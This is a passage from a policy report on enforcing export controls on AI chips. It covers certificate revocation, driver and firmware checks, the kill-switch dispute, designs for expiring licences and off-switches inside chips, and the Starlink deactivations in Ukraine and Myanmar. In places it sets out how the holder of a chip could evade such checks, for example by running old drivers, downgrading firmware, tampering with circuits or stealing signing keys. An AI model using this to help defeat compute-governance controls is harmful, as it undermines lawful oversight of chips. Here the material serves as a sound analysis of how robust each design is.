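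Google changed the design in response to problems like this. Under remote key provisioning, optional in Android 12 and required for new devices from Android 13, the factory records only a phone's public key. The phone later fetches short-lived certificates from Google's servers. If its key leaks, Google can stop issuing certificates to it without affecting other phones, but the leaked key remains usable until the current certificate expires. This is a reason to give each AI chip its own certificate, which would also make it possible to revoke one diverted GPU without affecting others.

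Intel and Google used revocation to respond to leaked keys and software flaws, not to penalize a device for where it went. Every relying service therefore had a security reason to honor their revocations, yet some still hesitated when it meant losing customers. Relying services have no such security reason to honor a revocation made because a chip was diverted.

### The 1,600 chips again

In the hypothetical case, the manufacturer has revoked 420 certificates. Of the diverted chips, 300 run in a closed private cluster. If their holder uses its own models and data, no broker receives a request, and the revocations have no effect. If the holder wants a closed model that its provider delivers encrypted, the broker should refuse to release the decryption key to any of the 300.

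If a customer renting any of the 100 diverted chips on the marketplace uses confidential computing, the customer's broker will refuse the chip at the next start, provided its policy still requires a "good" status. Ordinary GPU rentals involve no attestation, so the chips can still be rented out that way unless the marketplace itself checks them.

The 20 lawful chips revoked by mistake can cause other lawful chips to lose access to keys. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and a single request to NRAS can cover all eight and return one overall result. If a relying party sends the eight together and checks only the overall result, one revoked chip causes the whole server to fail. The operator's 1,200 lawful chips fill 150 servers. If the 20 revoked chips are in 20 different servers, 160 chips lose access to keys, 140 of which have valid certificates. If they are in three servers, only 24 chips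 lose access. A broker that checks the result for each chip could admit the others, or the operator could move the 20 into their own servers while it disputes the revocation.

An outage at NVIDIA would have even more uneven effects. While the OCSP service was down and no cached responses remained, none of the operator's 1,200 chips could get a new key for a confidential workload. The 300 chips in the closed cluster would keep running because they don't depend on responses from NVIDIA.

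## Drivers and firmware

Every GPU needs a driver to do any work, including the 300 diverted chips in the example's closed cluster, whose holder never contacts a key broker or a marketplace. If the driver or the chip's firmware blocked revoked chips, revocation could affect that cluster without any outsider running a check. How well this would work depends on who controls the driver and who controls the firmware.

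### Code on the server and code on the chip

A driver is the part of a server's operating system that starts the GPU and passes work to it. AI programs usually reach the driver through compute libraries, mainly NVIDIA's CUDA. The driver and libraries run on the server's main processor, so whoever administers the server can remove, replace or downgrade them.

An administrator can also rewrite part of the driver. With every Linux release, NVIDIA publishes the source code of the driver's core, the kernel modules, under licences that let anyone modify and compile it. Blackwell GPUs and later generations work only with this open version, but CUDA remains closed. Independent developers maintain a separate Linux driver, Nouveau, which can load NVIDIA's firmware, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Nouveau doesn't run CUDA, so it is currently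 of little use for AI.

Firmware runs on small processors inside the GPU. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip while it works, and its firmware comes as files packaged with the driver, as NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* explains. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) controls what the GSP may run. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how an H100 starts, and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives much the same sequence:

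1. When the power comes on, the FSP starts from code in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture.
2. The driver loads and tells the FSP where to find the GSP's first piece of firmware, along with its hash and signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and lets that piece run.
4. That piece checks and starts the GSP's main firmware.

Red Hat (2026) describes the aim as making sure that the device's owner has not tampered with the firmware. An owner can't run GSP firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed, but a signature doesn't show whether the firmware is the latest. The signed files are stored on the server's disk, and the owner can pick an older one unless the chip enforces a minimum version.

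| Software | Where it runs | Who can write it | What the chip's holder can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open kernel modules | Server | Anyone | Edit them, replace them or keep an old version |
| CUDA and other closed libraries | Server | NVIDIA | Keep an old version, or alter one with more effort |
| GSP firmware | Chip | NVIDIA | Choose among the signed versions that the chip accepts |
| FSP's read-only boot code | Chip | NVIDIA, before manufacture | Nothing, short of a physical attack on the chip |

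### Whether current drivers check for revocation

Drivers and firmware almost certainly don't enforce revocation. In the process that Gu and colleagues traced, the driver supplies some of the certificates, and a separate program, the verifier, sends the OCSP queries. The verifier even substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate in case someone has tampered with the driver, so it would be odd for the same design to rely on the driver to enforce revocation.

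According to NVIDIA, when confidential computing is on, a GPU cannot run workloads until someone sets it to a "Ready" state. Passing attestation doesn't set that state automatically, so the user or their management software has to set it. NVIDIA requires no such step when confidential computing is off. NVIDIA says its attestation toolkit can also attest some GPUs outside confidential computing, and that the agent for Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool, includes attestation checks. An operator has to install and run the toolkit or the agent to use these checks.

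This is still an inference, because NVIDIA's documents don't appear to state outright whether its drivers look up revocations. Anyone can search the published kernel modules for such a check, but not the closed libraries or the firmware. A hidden check could also go unnoticed for years if NVIDIA rarely revoked a chip.

NVIDIA's drivers do refuse some GPUs for other reasons. According to NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)*, that release will not start on certain Hopper GPUs whose vBIOS is older than a stated version. NVIDIA tells owners to update the vBIOS before upgrading the driver. An owner who updates neither can keep using the GPU with the old driver, and the holder of a revoked chip could do the same.

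### What a check in the driver would need

In a driver-based check, the driver would have to ask the chip to sign a nonce to establish which certificate the chip holds. It would then have to look up that certificate, either in a list that came with the driver or online, and refuse to start the chip if the certificate had been revoked. NVIDIA would also need some way to stop people from using drivers that lack the check.

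A driver could easily carry the revocation list. Even a list covering every chip in Epoch AI's median estimate would take up 18 megabytes, compared with 62 megabytes for the firmware files that Phoronix describes. But the list would be only as current as the driver. If NVIDIA released a driver every month and an operator upgraded once a year, a revocation could take up to 30 + 365 = 395 days to reach the server, and it would never reach a server whose operator didn't upgrade.

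An online lookup could be current to the day, but the driver would have to refuse to run the chip whenever the lookup failed, since the holder of a diverted chip can disconnect the server from the internet. That rule would also shut down lawful data centers that have no internet connection, unless NVIDIA gave them a signed revocation list to load offline.

Old drivers are the hardest part. NVIDIA has already published drivers that support every chip it has sold and contain no revocation check, and copies will remain in circulation whatever it releases next. Anyone who can compile the open kernel modules can also leave the check out.

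GPU attestation would not reveal the change either. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the GPU still passed the comparison with NVIDIA's driver reference file after they loaded a modified kernel module. A reply explains that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly". To check that the driver is unaltered, a customer has to rely on the attestation of the main processor's virtual machine.

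NVIDIA could instead put the check in CUDA, which is closed-source and which nearly all AI software for its chips depends on. Holders of chips already on the market could avoid the check by running old copies of CUDA, just as they could with old drivers. For future chips, NVIDIA could include the check in the first version of CUDA that supports them, so that every compatible version would have it. The holder would then have to alter closed software, which takes skill but is possible for someone with full control of the server.

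If NVIDIA released such a driver in the hypothetical case, with all 420 revoked certificates on its list, the holder of the 300 chips in the closed cluster would keep the old one. Whoever rents out the 100 chips might upgrade eventually, because customers want current software. The lawful operator would install the new driver at its next routine maintenance, and the 20 chips revoked by mistake would stop working. Until then, those chips would only have failed attestation and could still have run ordinary jobs.

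### Why firmware is stronger, and why it must come before sale

Holders can't edit out a check in firmware, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. But they can avoid the check by continuing to load the previous version, whose signature is still valid.

Chip makers can prevent firmware downgrades with anti-rollback. The chip stores a minimum version number in fuses, tiny links that can be blown but never restored, and rejects any firmware below that number. NVIDIA describes fuses of this kind in its platform for cars. It burns them on the production line, and software cannot change them. Raising the minimum after sale also requires fuses that the chip's own firmware can blow. Each increase uses at least one fuse, so raising the minimum monthly for five years would take at least 60.

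Data-center GPUs may have something similar. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that downgrading servers from version 1.8.0 or later of the Hopper board firmware to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This could mean that the board blocks the older version, or only that NVIDIA won't help anyone who installs it.

Even perfect anti-rollback only stops a chip's holder from returning to an older version after installing a newer one. Suppose a smuggled chip runs version 10, and NVIDIA signs version 11, which lists that chip as revoked and raises the minimum version to 11. The minimum rises only on chips that install version 11, so the smuggler's customer can stay on version 10 and lose only what requires version 11.

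To reach that customer, the chip would have to refuse to start without something recent, and that rule would have to be built into the boot process at the factory. NVIDIA can't add it to the read-only code later. It could add the rule to updatable firmware, but the people it was aimed at would not install the update. Any firmware check that NVIDIA designs now would therefore miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers may already have moved to China.

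A check at boot also needs outside information, which reaches the GPU only through the holder's server. The proposed solution is firmware that periodically requires a fresh signed permission. Without that, the chip could at best remember a revocation it had already received. Hopper and Blackwell chips already keep some settings through a restart, such as whether confidential computing is on, according to the Linux kernel documentation, but software can change these. Only NVIDIA's signature should be able to clear a "revoked" setting, which would still allow a mistaken revocation to be undone.

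### The mining limit of 2021 and the stolen certificates of 2022

NVIDIA has tried once before to stop owners from using its GPUs in a way it disapproved of. In February 2021, during a graphics card shortage, it announced that the GeForce RTX 3060 would mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. The limit relied on the driver, the card's firmware and the chip together, which made it stronger than a driver check alone.

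Within weeks, NVIDIA mistakenly released software that lifted its limit on Ethereum mining speed for some cards. It extended the limit to other models that May, and a year later miners could run most of them at full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and NVIDIA removed the limit from its drivers soon after.

The mining limit had to detect a kind of computation while it ran, whereas a revocation check has the easier task of identifying a chip, which can prove its identity with a signature. But the incentive to bypass revocation is stronger, because miners went to this trouble over cards that cost a few hundred dollars, and a data-center GPU costs tens of thousands.

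In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and demanded, among other things, that it remove the limit. The group published stolen files that included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired years earlier, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them so that old hardware would keep working. Within days, criminals were using them to sign malware.

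Those certificates were for signing Windows software, not GPU firmware. A stolen firmware-signing key could do more damage to a revocation scheme, because anyone who had it could sign firmware that omits the revocation check. NVIDIA could stop using the key for new chips, but chips already sold might still accept it.

### Withdrawing updates, support and repair

If NVIDIA can't disable a diverted chip, it can stop giving the holder support, such as driver and firmware updates. This works more slowly, and the EAR's ban on servicing may require it anyway once NVIDIA knows of the diversion. The evidence on whether it hurts the holder is mixed.

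The best argument for withholding driver and firmware updates is the Chinese telecoms company ZTE's shutdown under a denial order in 2018, but ZTE made products and needed a steady supply of components. A company that already has its GPUs needs much less from its supplier, and it can get most updates without NVIDIA's help because the Linux driver, its source code and the GSP firmware are all on public servers. To cut off access, NVIDIA would have to put the files behind a login for everyone, and one lawful customer could still pass on a copy.

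Restricting repairs looks like a better means of enforcement, since chips fail and spare parts are physical. But in July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA AI chips that the US bars from sale to China. One said it handled up to 500 a month. NVIDIA responded that using restricted chips without its approved support made no technical or economic sense.

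If 5 percent of chips failed each year, the 466,000 in Epoch AI's median estimate would produce about 23,000 failures annually. Four firms as large as one repairer claimed to be could handle that number, although some faults can't be repaired. Without any repairs, a cluster of 300 chips would still have about 257 working after three years. Faster chips would by then have reduced the value of the whole cluster, so losing support would add modestly to that decline.

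Software may matter more in the long run. New AI programs eventually stop working with old versions of CUDA, so a holder who can't upgrade can run only older programs. But no one has published a measurement of how much this hinders operators of diverted chips, and those with good engineers can adapt new programs to old libraries for years.

### The dispute over kill switches

Critics regard a mechanism that lets a chip's maker stop it from running as a kill switch. China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20 in July 2025 over possible "tracking and positioning", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The regulator also claimed that American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be shut down remotely, but it offered no technical evidence in public.

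NVIDIA answered in August with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in English and Chinese. It repeated its denial and argued that no GPU should have a kill switch or backdoor. Outsiders can't fully confirm the denial, because most of the relevant firmware is closed. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned data, and no public document explains what they do. The researchers were looking for leaks of customers' data, and they found no kill switch.

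NVIDIA's main security argument is that a remote control creates a single point of failure, which attackers would try to take over. The control would also be permanent, since the hardware's owner could not remove it. NVIDIA lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the machines that use its GPUs. Most proposals cover only advanced data-center chips, so fewer users would be exposed than that list suggests, but hospitals and governments use data centers too.

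The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy group, adds that the United States and its allies run the same chips that smugglers divert, so an enemy who learned to trigger the switch could use it against them. If export rules later changed, security teams would still have to guard the mechanism in older chips, even though it was no longer needed.

Both cite the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device whose keys the US government could recover. It is a weaker precedent than they suggest. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption while making the government's access useless. This supports the view that determined owners will get around a built-in control more than the view that strangers will take it over.

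Supporters of chips that can be disabled argue that export controls apply when a chip is sold and have little force after it is exported. Disabling a chip would work even in a closed private cluster. To answer the security objection, they propose design safeguards. Ansari describes proposals that would require a majority of several governments to approve a shutdown, so that a single government or someone with one stolen key could not order it. Other proposals use open-source security processors that anyone can audit, or circuits that wipe their secrets if someone opens the chip.

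Supporters of a kill switch could add that owners already depend on the key that one company, NVIDIA, uses to sign firmware. But an owner can decline a firmware update, while a kill switch is meant to work on owners who would decline. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative because many states would not accept one party holding that power.

The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of the same name but, like NVIDIA, opposes kill switches, which it says the bill does not require. It favours location checks that a software update could add. NVIDIA had said that optional software under the user's control was acceptable, but it has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign cloud providers. That software still does not switch chips off.

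The sharpest disagreement is over how a switch would be triggered. If a chip waited for a shutdown command, a smuggler who controls the network could block it. To work against smugglers, the switch would have to stop the chip unless it kept receiving permission to run. An outage at the issuer, or an attack on it, could then stop lawful chips around the world, so NVIDIA's objection applies most strongly to the design most likely to work against smugglers.

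## Licence servers and permissions that expire

An expiring licence could give a chip continuing permission to run. It is a signed message that lets the chip or its software work for a limited time or a limited amount of computing. The chip stops when the licence runs out unless someone renews it, whereas a chip with a revoked certificate keeps working until someone refuses it. Short-lived web certificates also need regular renewal, but a website whose certificate expires keeps running and loses only its visitors' trust.

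Licences let the issuer act without knowing where a chip is. When NVIDIA could not find some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips in late 2025, it had too little reason to revoke them as diverted, but it would have been fair to ask the company to produce each chip before renewing that chip's licence.

A front company in Malaysia could keep requesting licences for chips it had smuggled to China and forward the licences there, since each is a small file. It would have to keep lying for as long as the chips ran, whereas the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly needed to fool only a few visitors. But an issuer that renews for everyone who asks stops nobody, so licensing needs inspections and location checks as much as revocation does.

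### NVIDIA's licences for virtual GPUs

NVIDIA already issues expiring licences for its vGPU software, which divides a physical GPU among several virtual machines. A virtual machine borrows a licence from a server when it starts and returns the licence when it shuts down. A sample status report in NVIDIA's documentation shows a licence that expires the next day.

The customer can use a licence server that NVIDIA hosts or run one in its own data center. The on-premises server has no connection to NVIDIA, so an administrator downloads the licences from a portal and uploads them by hand. Starting with version 3.4 of NVIDIA's licensing system, the file that sets up such a server expires three years after it is downloaded. A machine without a network connection can use a licence file stored on its own disk.

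A virtual machine that never obtains a licence works normally for 20 minutes. According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, programs that use CUDA then slow down, and after 24 hours their calls to CUDA fail. For the current compute version, NVIDIA says that performance falls to an idle level after 20 minutes. A machine that had a licence but lost contact with NVIDIA's hosted server gets a seven-day grace period by default. Full speed returns once it has a valid licence again. The longer period is sensible because a customer who had a licence yesterday is more likely to have lost a connection than to have stolen anything.

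To guard against users turning back the clock, the system also refuses a licence if the client's and server's clocks differ by more than 10 minutes. NVIDIA acknowledges that this blocks some honest customers, commonly when one machine fails to adjust for daylight saving time.

These licences would do little against diversion. Each one covers a software product and comes from a customer's pool, so revoking a chip's certificate doesn't affect it. A company that runs CUDA programs directly on whole GPUs, as a large AI cluster normally does, doesn't need the vGPU software. For some other uses, NVIDIA enforces its licences only by contract, and its status command reports the product as licensed even though the machine has borrowed no licence. Where software enforces the licence, that software runs on a server the holder controls. NVIDIA has shown, though, that it can issue expiring licences to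 paying customers, including isolated ones.

### Offline licensing through a firmware update

In January 2024, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposed moving the check into the chip. Both reports called this offline licensing, because the chip needs a current licence but no live connection. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version he could, which a firmware update might deliver.

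Each of Petrie's licences names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a number of clock cycles, and a regulator signs it. The chip's firmware handles it as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks for an unused licence in the chip's memory.
2. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence names this chip, and confirms that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
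3. It records the number permanently and adds the cycles to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which lasts just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly an H100's speed. Because the licence counts cycles, the chip doesn't need to track the date, and the holder can't extend the licence by turning back a clock. But a switched-off chip uses no cycles, and an operator who expected to be refused new licences could stockpile them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof, through attestation, that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

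The design needs a chip that runs only signed firmware, refuses to go back to older versions, and has a fixed identity and some memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie infers that the H100 has all of these from an NVIDIA product brief that mentions secure boot and rollback protection. He could not establish how much protected memory is free, and guesses at tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence uses up one bit, five years of weekly licences would need 260 bits and five years of monthly ones would need 60, so a shortage of bits could force the regulator to issue longer licences. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a random number at every start and wait for a signed reply. The chip would then need no record of old licences, but it could not restart without the regulator.

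Chips already in use could be included if their owners installed the update. Petrie estimated three months for a prototype, six for a more robust version and a year to deployment. He would make the update a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. Holders of smuggled chips would ignore it, but a chip updated before it was diverted would still need licences afterwards, provided older firmware was locked out. If the hypothetical operator had updated its 1,600 chips before 400 of them left, the 300 in the closed cluster would stop working once their licences ran out, without any outsider having to check them.

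That holds only if nobody finds a way round the firmware. If NVIDIA signed a flawed release, a holder could keep a chip on that release and exploit the flaw indefinitely. The holder could also tamper with the wiring that feeds the meter. Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible for a reseller but much less so for a state. No manufacturer has announced such firmware.

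### Off-switches in the circuits

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, tried to avoid depending on one piece of firmware by using thousands of small security blocks, the design that Ansari's review describes. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as part of an addition circuit or a switch that routes data. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority. The authority signs the number, and the block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit. A valid licence raises the block's allowance, and every operation lowers it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function, and the chip's results become useless.

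An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks, one by one, without damaging the logic around them. The chip also holds no secret to steal, since the key it uses can be public. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take at most 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. He designs mainly against a secret project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a state that attacks the chips openly as a harder case, and some of his extra designs, including blocks that use no cryptography, are meant for it.

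This approach is less convenient than using firmware. The allowance is zero whenever the power comes on, so a chip needs a new licence after every restart. Each request sends out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data per chip, and the operators of an isolated data center may suspect that it contains their secrets. A design error in the blocks could also stop lawful chips from working.

| | vGPU licences | Offline licensing in firmware | Embedded off-switch |
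| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What enforces it | NVIDIA's driver software | The chip's signed firmware | Thousands of circuits in the chip |
| What the hardware needs | A GPU that supports vGPU | Secure boot, rollback protection, protected memory, a fixed identity | New circuits, added at the design stage |
| Can chips already sold take part? | Yes, if the holder uses vGPU software | Perhaps, if the holder installs the update | No |
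| State in 2026 | In commercial use | Published design | Published design |

Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful than Petrie about updating old chips. They think operating licences probably require manufacturers to harden chips in the factory, and that designs able to resist a determined adversary may be difficult to achieve. In April 2026, Ansari still classed enforcement inside the hardware as "largely theoretical".

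### Representative Foster's plan

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has worked as a physicist and designed chips, wants the law to stop chips from booting unless they are properly licensed under export controls. The bill he described in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) would have the Commerce Department write rules for this and for tracking chips after sale. He accepted that the boot rule would be technically harder than tracking.

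Only the tracking part reached Congress. Reuters reported that Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the House version of the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster as a co-lead. The bill would not allow anyone to disable a chip found in the wrong place.

Foster has since returned to the boot rule. Infobae, an Argentine news site summarising an MIT Technology Review article in late 2026, reports that he will propose a stricter law the following year. Operators of advanced processors would need licences, and each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. Foster has not yet published a text that says who would issue the licences, how long they would last or whether the rule would cover chips already sold. Petrie's two papers suggest that manufacturers would have either one year of work or several, depending on whether those chips were covered.

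### How long a licence should last

A licence that lasts too long gives a diverted chip months of free use, and one that is too short stops honest chips whenever the issuer has a bad day. Suppose that a licence lasts *L* days and the operator renews it every *R* days, each time restoring the full *L*. If the issuer decides at some random moment to refuse a chip, the chip is on average halfway between two renewals, and it keeps running on what remains:

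*average time a refused chip runs on = L − R/2*

If a licence lasts *L* days and chips renew every *R* days, a chip has *L* − *R* days left just before it renews, so an outage no longer than that stops no honest chips. A longer outage, of *D* days, stops a share of honest chips equal to (*D* − (*L* − *R*))/*R*, up to 100 percent.

If a licence lasts 30 days and operators renew it only when it expires, a chip keeps running for an average of 15 days after the decision to refuse it renewal, because its licence is on average 15 days old by then. A 3-day outage of the licence server stops 3/30, or 10 percent, of legitimate chips. If operators renew every 15 days instead, the average licence is 7.5 days old, so a refused chip keeps running for an average of 22.5 days, but outages of up to 15 days stop no legitimate chips.

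| Licence | Renewal | A refused chip runs on, on average | Longest outage that stops no honest chip | Honest chips stopped by a 3-day outage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | On expiry | 15 days | None | 10% |
| 30 days | Every 15 days | 22.5 days | 15 days | 0% |
| 7 days | Daily | 6.5 days | 6 days | 0% |

A weekly licence with daily renewal does better than a 30-day licence renewed on expiry in both respects, but needs 30 times as many requests. A chip that gets no renewal can't distinguish a refusal from a breakdown, so if it can survive an outage of six days, it can also survive a refusal for at least six days. Frequent renewal removes the waste, but it can't make a chip stop sooner after a refusal than it would in an outage.

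The 10 percent figure is based on expiry dates falling evenly across the month. The hypothetical operator has 1,200 lawful chips, so 120 would stop during the 3-day outage, for a day and a half each on average, and it would lose 180 chip-days. The loss would be larger if the operator were running one training job across all 1,200 chips, because 40 licences expire each day and such a job generally halts when any chip stops. That operator might prefer to have all its licences expire together and accept a one-in-ten chance that the outage stops every chip.

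In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its allowance. The firmware version can keep spare licences in memory to use after a restart. The embedded version can't, because each licence is tied to a random number that the block generates after the power returns. A site using the embedded version that lost power during an outage at the issuer would therefore stay down, however early it had renewed.

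Early renewal also helps operators whose chips the issuer refuses by mistake. With renewal every 15 days, the operator of the 20 wrongly listed chips would see the refusal at least 15 days before any of them stopped, whereas renewal on expiry would reveal it only when they stopped.

### Starlink terminals in Ukraine and Myanmar

No one has tried this on AI chips, but SpaceX can do something similar with Starlink, its satellite internet service. A Starlink terminal is useless without the company's satellites, so SpaceX can disable any terminal, anywhere, by refusing to serve it. In the past year or so it has done this on a large scale in Myanmar, where it blocked a list of terminals, and in Ukraine, where it allowed only the terminals on a list.

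In early February 2026, according to Kolomychenko (2026), SpaceX agreed with the Ukrainian authorities to curb the Russian army's unauthorised use of Starlink. It began deactivating terminals in Ukraine whose users had not registered them through DELTA, a Ukrainian military platform, or Diia, a government services portal. Owners had to supply identifiers such as the kit number on the box, the terminal ID and the account number (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Countering russian drones*). Because any unregistered terminal stopped working, nobody had to find the Russian ones.

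It seems to have worked quickly. UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* quotes Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that Russian troop control had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a more measured source in Ukraine's General Staff, who described communication problems and fewer attacks along parts of the front. Both are Ukrainian military sources with an interest in the result.

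The same adviser admitted that Ukrainian soldiers who had not submitted their private terminals in time had problems. *How to complete Starlink verification*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that civilians had to register in person at service centers, where queues formed early in the morning because Russian strikes had cut the power. Approval took up to 48 hours. Owners could not check whether their terminals were on the list, and when asked how to appeal against a block, the ministry replied that this was a security matter. But it promised that terminals blocked for late registration would work again once registered.

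Arab News' *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers* reported on 22 October 2025 that SpaceX had cut off more than 2,500 devices at compounds in Myanmar where criminals run online fraud. The US Justice Department followed in November with seizure warrants for Starlink terminals in scam compounds. According to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*, the warrants indicated that SpaceX should disable service to the specific devices. This is a closer precedent for a government order to revoke named devices than anything in chip exports, though the warrants applied to a company that was still providing a service.

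Honest users lost service too. DVB, a Burmese news organisation, reports that ordinary citizens and resistance groups struggled to restore their connections after the deactivations. It is unclear how many were affected. EU SEE's *SpaceX Crackdown on Scam Centers in Myanmar Cuts Vital Communication Lifelines*, a civil-society alert, gives the number of dishes in use in the country as just over 3,000. If that were right, SpaceX would have cut off most of them, so the true total is probably higher. Amnesty International's *In Myanmar, civilians bear consequences of Starlink cuts* (2026) reports that the military has wholly or partly blocked the internet in an estimated 131 townships, where schools, hospitals and aid groups rely on Starlink. Human Rights Myanmar, an advocacy group, argued that a blanket ban would hurt civilians without stopping the fraud syndicates, which have the money to relocate.

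Ukraine's method would not have solved this problem in Myanmar. Ukrainians could register because their own government wanted them connected. Starlink has no licence to operate in Myanmar, and a resistance group could hardly give its terminal's number to the military it was fighting. Expiring licences for chips would raise the same questions of whom an honest foreign operator applies to and whether it dares to apply. A research lab in a country on bad terms with Washington might formally qualify but still not want to send a US agency a monthly inventory.

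The comparison also makes chip licensing look easier than it would be in one way. SpaceX didn't have to add a control to its terminals, since they always needed its satellites. A GPU needs nothing from NVIDIA to compute, so a manufacturer would have to build in the dependence, and the holder would have a reason to remove it.

### Dependence, attacks and lost customers

Opponents of kill switches object to creating that dependence. When Intel closed its old attestation service in 2025, some processors could no longer be authenticated, but they still worked. If a licence issuer closed, went bankrupt or lost its funding, chips that depended on it would stop working. A government that dropped its export controls would have to keep issuing licences for years or send every chip a permanent one.

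Petrie recommends that licences last for days, to leave time to repair a broken connection, and suggests that in an emergency someone could carry them to the site on a storage device. This is a good defence against an attacker who only floods the issuer's servers with traffic, because with weekly licences renewed daily, the attack would have to last more than six days to make any licence expire.

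The signing keys are harder to protect. A thief who copied them could write unlimited licences, and smuggled chips would run as before. An attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. He also suggests separate keys for separate batches of chips, which limits the damage from either kind of attack.

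Sharing control among several parties helps less with licences than with revocation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) advises caution with verification tools that can also punish, and suggests that several parties approve any enforcement action. If revoking a certificate takes several signatures, a high threshold protects lawful owners. A high threshold for renewing licences does the opposite. If four of five governments must sign each renewal, any two can stop every chip by withholding their signatures. If one signature is enough, all five must agree to stop a chip, but a thief needs only one government's key to renew licences. A middle threshold is a compromise, and it would be hard to find five governments that everyone trusts to keep signing during a war.

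Foreign buyers may avoid chips that could be stopped from abroad. ActuIA's *Foster Bill*, a French trade article on the 2025 plan, expresses doubt that other countries would readily accept tracking and security modules in their chips. That is opinion, and no one has measured how many sales a licence requirement would lose. China's questioning of NVIDIA over the H20 does suggest how such buyers would react to a chip that really could be stopped this way. The first maker to require licences would bear any lost sales, unless its competitors had to do the same.

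Petrie also expects licensing to win some customers, since a government that could stop a chip later might let manufacturers sell it to buyers whom the export rules now exclude. A company in a country that can't buy the best chips at all might accept a licensed one. Chinese companies that can already get unlicensed chips from smugglers have less reason to, at least until the new generation contains the lock and the old chips are no longer worth running.

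## Clouds, colocation sites, marketplaces and their customers

Smuggled chips contain no such lock, but many of their holders still need something from other companies, such as a building with enough electricity or customers who will pay to rent the chips. A company that supplies either could check a chip's certificate and refuse to deal with the chip if the certificate has been revoked.

### Four kinds of host

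Hosts differ in how much they know about a chip and how much control they have over it.

| Host | What it controls | When it could check | What refusal means | What it would lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud that owns its chips | The chips and servers | On delivery, and when a server joins the cluster | Sending the chips back | Time, and the price if the seller won't refund it |
| Colocation site, which rents space and power to other companies' machines | The building and the electricity | Before a tenant moves in, then at agreed intervals | Cutting the power | A tenant with a long lease |
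| Marketplace, which rents out strangers' GPUs | Listings and payments | At listing and at each rental | Removing the listing | Its commission |
| Reseller of another cloud's capacity | A contract and remote access | Whenever it takes on capacity | Buying elsewhere | Capacity it has promised to its own customers |

A cloud that buys its own chips can make each one sign a nonce before paying the final invoice, and it knows which seller to send a revoked chip back to. This catches chips that were diverted earlier, such as those stolen from a warehouse. It is useless if the cloud is diverting chips, because the cloud would be checking itself. Outsiders have to check a company like Megaspeed. According to CBS News, NVIDIA plans to make some overseas AI clouds use Fleet Intelligence, which would let Commerce Department auditors check them.

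A colocation site can refuse service most forcefully, by cutting a tenant's power, but it has the least information about the equipment it hosts. Tenants usually lock their equipment in cages and give the site no login, so staff see only deliveries and power use. To check certificates, the site would need a lease that requires tenants to answer attestation requests. Cutting the power would stop even a tenant with no outside customers, as Malaysia's advice to its data centers about the blacklisted firms implies. But a site that cut off a lawful tenant by mistake could face a large claim for damages, so few sites would act on a revocation list without a clear contractual right.

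A marketplace rarely knows where its suppliers bought their GPUs, but it can check the GPUs more often than other hosts can, because it can do so at each rental. A reseller can check only what its own supplier lets it see.

### Fake GPUs on a marketplace

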